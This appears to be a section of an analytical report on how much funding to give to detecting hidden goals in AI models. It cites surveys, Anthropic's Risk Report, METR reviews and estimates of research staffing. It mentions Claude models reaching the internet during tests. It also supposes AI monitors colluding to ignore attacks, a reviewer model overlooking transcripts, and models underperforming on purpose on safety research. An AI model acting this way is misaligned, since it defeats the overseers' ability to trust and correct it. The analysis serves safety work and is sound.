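The most direct evidence about priorities comes from a survey of people who lead work on existential risk. Before a meeting in 2026, the organisers asked attendees whether their community should put more or fewer resources into work on various dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Of the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, 43 wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. The average answer was +0.78 for that danger and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI.

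On average, these leaders wanted to shift effort away from misaligned AI, but only slightly. If nine of them had answered one step higher, the average would have been positive. Respondents who thought AI had an even chance of being able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on takeover, while those who expected this later leaned towards less. People who expect more time may think that ordinary progress in alignment will deal with the problem.

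The organisers also asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources and let each person choose up to three. About 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of the 14 options, well below advocacy and policy.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and encouraged them to read essays about human takeovers. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the essays. The critic also found the question ambiguous, because some people may have imagined dividing a fixed budget and others a growing one. Using the answers in the sum is also a problem because the organisers did not ask about hidden-goal detection, and someone who wants more work on human takeovers may well want better tests for secret loyalties.

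### Whether more money would find more hidden goals

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no established way to measure whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken human control or take over. Companies publish their models' results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Without a reliable measure, it is hard to estimate what another grant would achieve.

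The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which has to make this kind of judgment about its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic doesn't know about. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current ones, and its alignment assessment, where audits for hidden goals matter most. Anthropic argues separately that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. One limitation it lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

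METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing.

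A sceptic could conclude that further money may achieve little, since a well-funded company still can't produce an audit that outside experts would rely on. A supporter could reply that further work might reduce the remaining uncertainty. The review is compatible with both views because it assesses how far audits currently fall short, not how quickly more money would improve them.

Jurkovic and colleagues considered the risk low because current models have limited capabilities, a reason that will stop applying as models improve. Unless alignment training or safeguards improve too, the probability of takeover used in the calculation should rise, and so should the value of detection. Someone who holds View A because today's models are too weak to take over should therefore expect to revise it.

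Outsiders will often have to take such judgments on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to a great deal of private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. The assessment was about how much AI speeds up research, but a funder trying to learn how well a company's private audits work could face the same problem.

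Audits do have one advantage in tractability, because all copies of a model share the same parameters and one successful audit can expose a goal that would otherwise have affected a million uses. Critch calculated that to be just 55% sure that a million AI operations will all be safe, someone must be about 99.99994% sure of each. No auditor could achieve that by examining every operation separately. Reckless behaviour that arises only in unusual circumstances is harder to address with a single audit.

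### How many people already work on it

One more researcher usually adds less to a field that already has many. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many full-time staff work on each of several dozen research agendas. The table gives the estimates most directly relevant to hidden goals.

| Research agenda | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Tests for deception | 30–80 |
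| Tests for scheming | 30–60 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 |
| Tests for deliberate underperformance | 10–50 |
| Comparing a model before and after further training | 10–30 |

These agendas have between 110 and 310 people in total, though the true number may be lower because some researchers work on more than one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government all fund part of this work. The review also covers six agendas on interactions among many AI systems, people and institutions, and lists "Gradual Disempowerment" under one of them. Those six have about 40 to 65 people in total.

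Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and left out policy and most work on misuse, so the comparison is rough. Many people who study how AI affects institutions work in economics, law or political science and would not appear in the review.

To illustrate how much crowding could matter, suppose that the value of one more researcher is proportional to the size of the problem divided by the number of people already working on it. Assume that 200 people work on detection and 50 on gradual disempowerment. Under View A, another researcher is worth 3.35 ÷ 200 ≈ 0.017 in detection and 6 ÷ 50 = 0.12 in disempowerment, about seven times as much. Under View B, another researcher is worth 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05 in detection and 1 ÷ 50 = 0.02 in disempowerment, so detection is still worth two and a half times as much.

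Crowding therefore strengthens the case for a low ranking under View A, but the ranking under View B stays high. The model also includes the assumption that both problems are equally easy to work on, which Duvenaud doubts. If progress on disempowerment were seven times as hard to make, its advantage under View A would disappear.

Some parts of detection are more neglected than others. Companies have a commercial reason to find accidental flaws in their models but little reason to pay for a search that might implicate their chief executive. According to the review, only about 5 to 20 people work on defences against poisoned training data, which is one way to plant a hidden goal. A funder worried about secret loyalties could add more by funding that work, or auditors who don't depend on the companies, than by funding another general test for scheming.

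### When other remedies depend on detection

The sum treats the routes as independent. It counts detection as useful only for preventing catastrophes partly caused by a hidden goal. But many remedies for the other routes also rely on AI, including Davidson's truthful advisers and the models that filter out misuse. If hidden goals corrupted those systems, the remedies could fail, and detection would be worth more than the sum shows.

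Companies already rely on AI in this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for other cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during tests. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that should have been included. Anthropic then ran a broader scan of about 481 million, which flagged 9.2 million, and had Claude review those. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

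A Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts because people would have taken far too long to read them. Anyone reassured by the result is therefore trusting one Claude model's judgment of others, and a reviewer with a hidden goal might have had a reason to overlook some transcripts. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the review found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it worked.

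AI is also taking on more of the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated R&D. If AI systems do most of the work on safeguards, a hidden goal could lead them to do slightly worse work on the projects most likely to expose it, and their human colleagues might notice only that progress was slow.

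Such failures could also happen together. If three monitors each miss one attack in five, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given attack less than 1% of the time. But three copies of a model with the same hidden goal might all ignore the same attack on purpose.

How much this adds depends on how much the remedies rely on AI. Under View A, 13 of the 15 points come from routes other than takeover. Suppose new remedies could prevent 30% of that, or 3.9 points. If half of their benefit depends on AI systems, and there is a 10% chance that hidden goals make those systems useless for this purpose, the expected loss is about 0.2 points, which adds only 6% to the 3.35 points already at stake. If 80% of the benefit depends on AI and the chance is 50%, the expected loss is 1.56 points, and the amount at stake rises by almost half.

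A sceptic can reply that someone with View A has no reason to accept the larger figure. If hidden goals were common enough to have a 50% chance of ruining society's AI advisers, monitors and researchers, a takeover would presumably be much more likely than 2%. If the sceptic is right, the argument about dependence persuades only people who already hold something like View B.

The reply is convincing for accidental goals but not for planted ones. Someone can believe that training rarely produces schemers and still expect powerful people, who have obvious motives, to tamper with a president's advisers or a company's monitors. For that person, secret loyalties are a direct cause of coups and also a threat to the remedies.

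People can often check an AI system's work without knowing whether to trust the system. Engineers can test a software patch regardless of who or what wrote it. Advice about a rival government's intentions is much harder to test, but leaders can at least compare the answers of independently developed systems. Other remedies don't need AI. Better ventilation limits the spread of a disease, and requiring two officers to approve an order makes a coup harder, even if every model in the country has a hidden goal.

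Detection also depends on other work, because an audit achieves little if a company can bury the result. In the earlier example, detection lost three quarters of its value when the developer acted on 20% of findings instead of 80%. The case that detection depends on regulation, independent access and whistleblower protection is therefore about as strong as the case that they depend on detection. A funder who gave detection extra credit for supporting other work would have to give institutional work the same kind of credit.

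Even if other remedies do depend on detecting hidden goals, that justifies spending on detection only until it is good enough for those remedies to rely on. Once leaders had good grounds to trust an adviser, slightly more accurate audits would do little more for the remedies that rely on that adviser. METR's review suggests that auditors are still well short of that point, so for now the dependence is a reason for more detection work, especially on the systems that other safeguards rely on.
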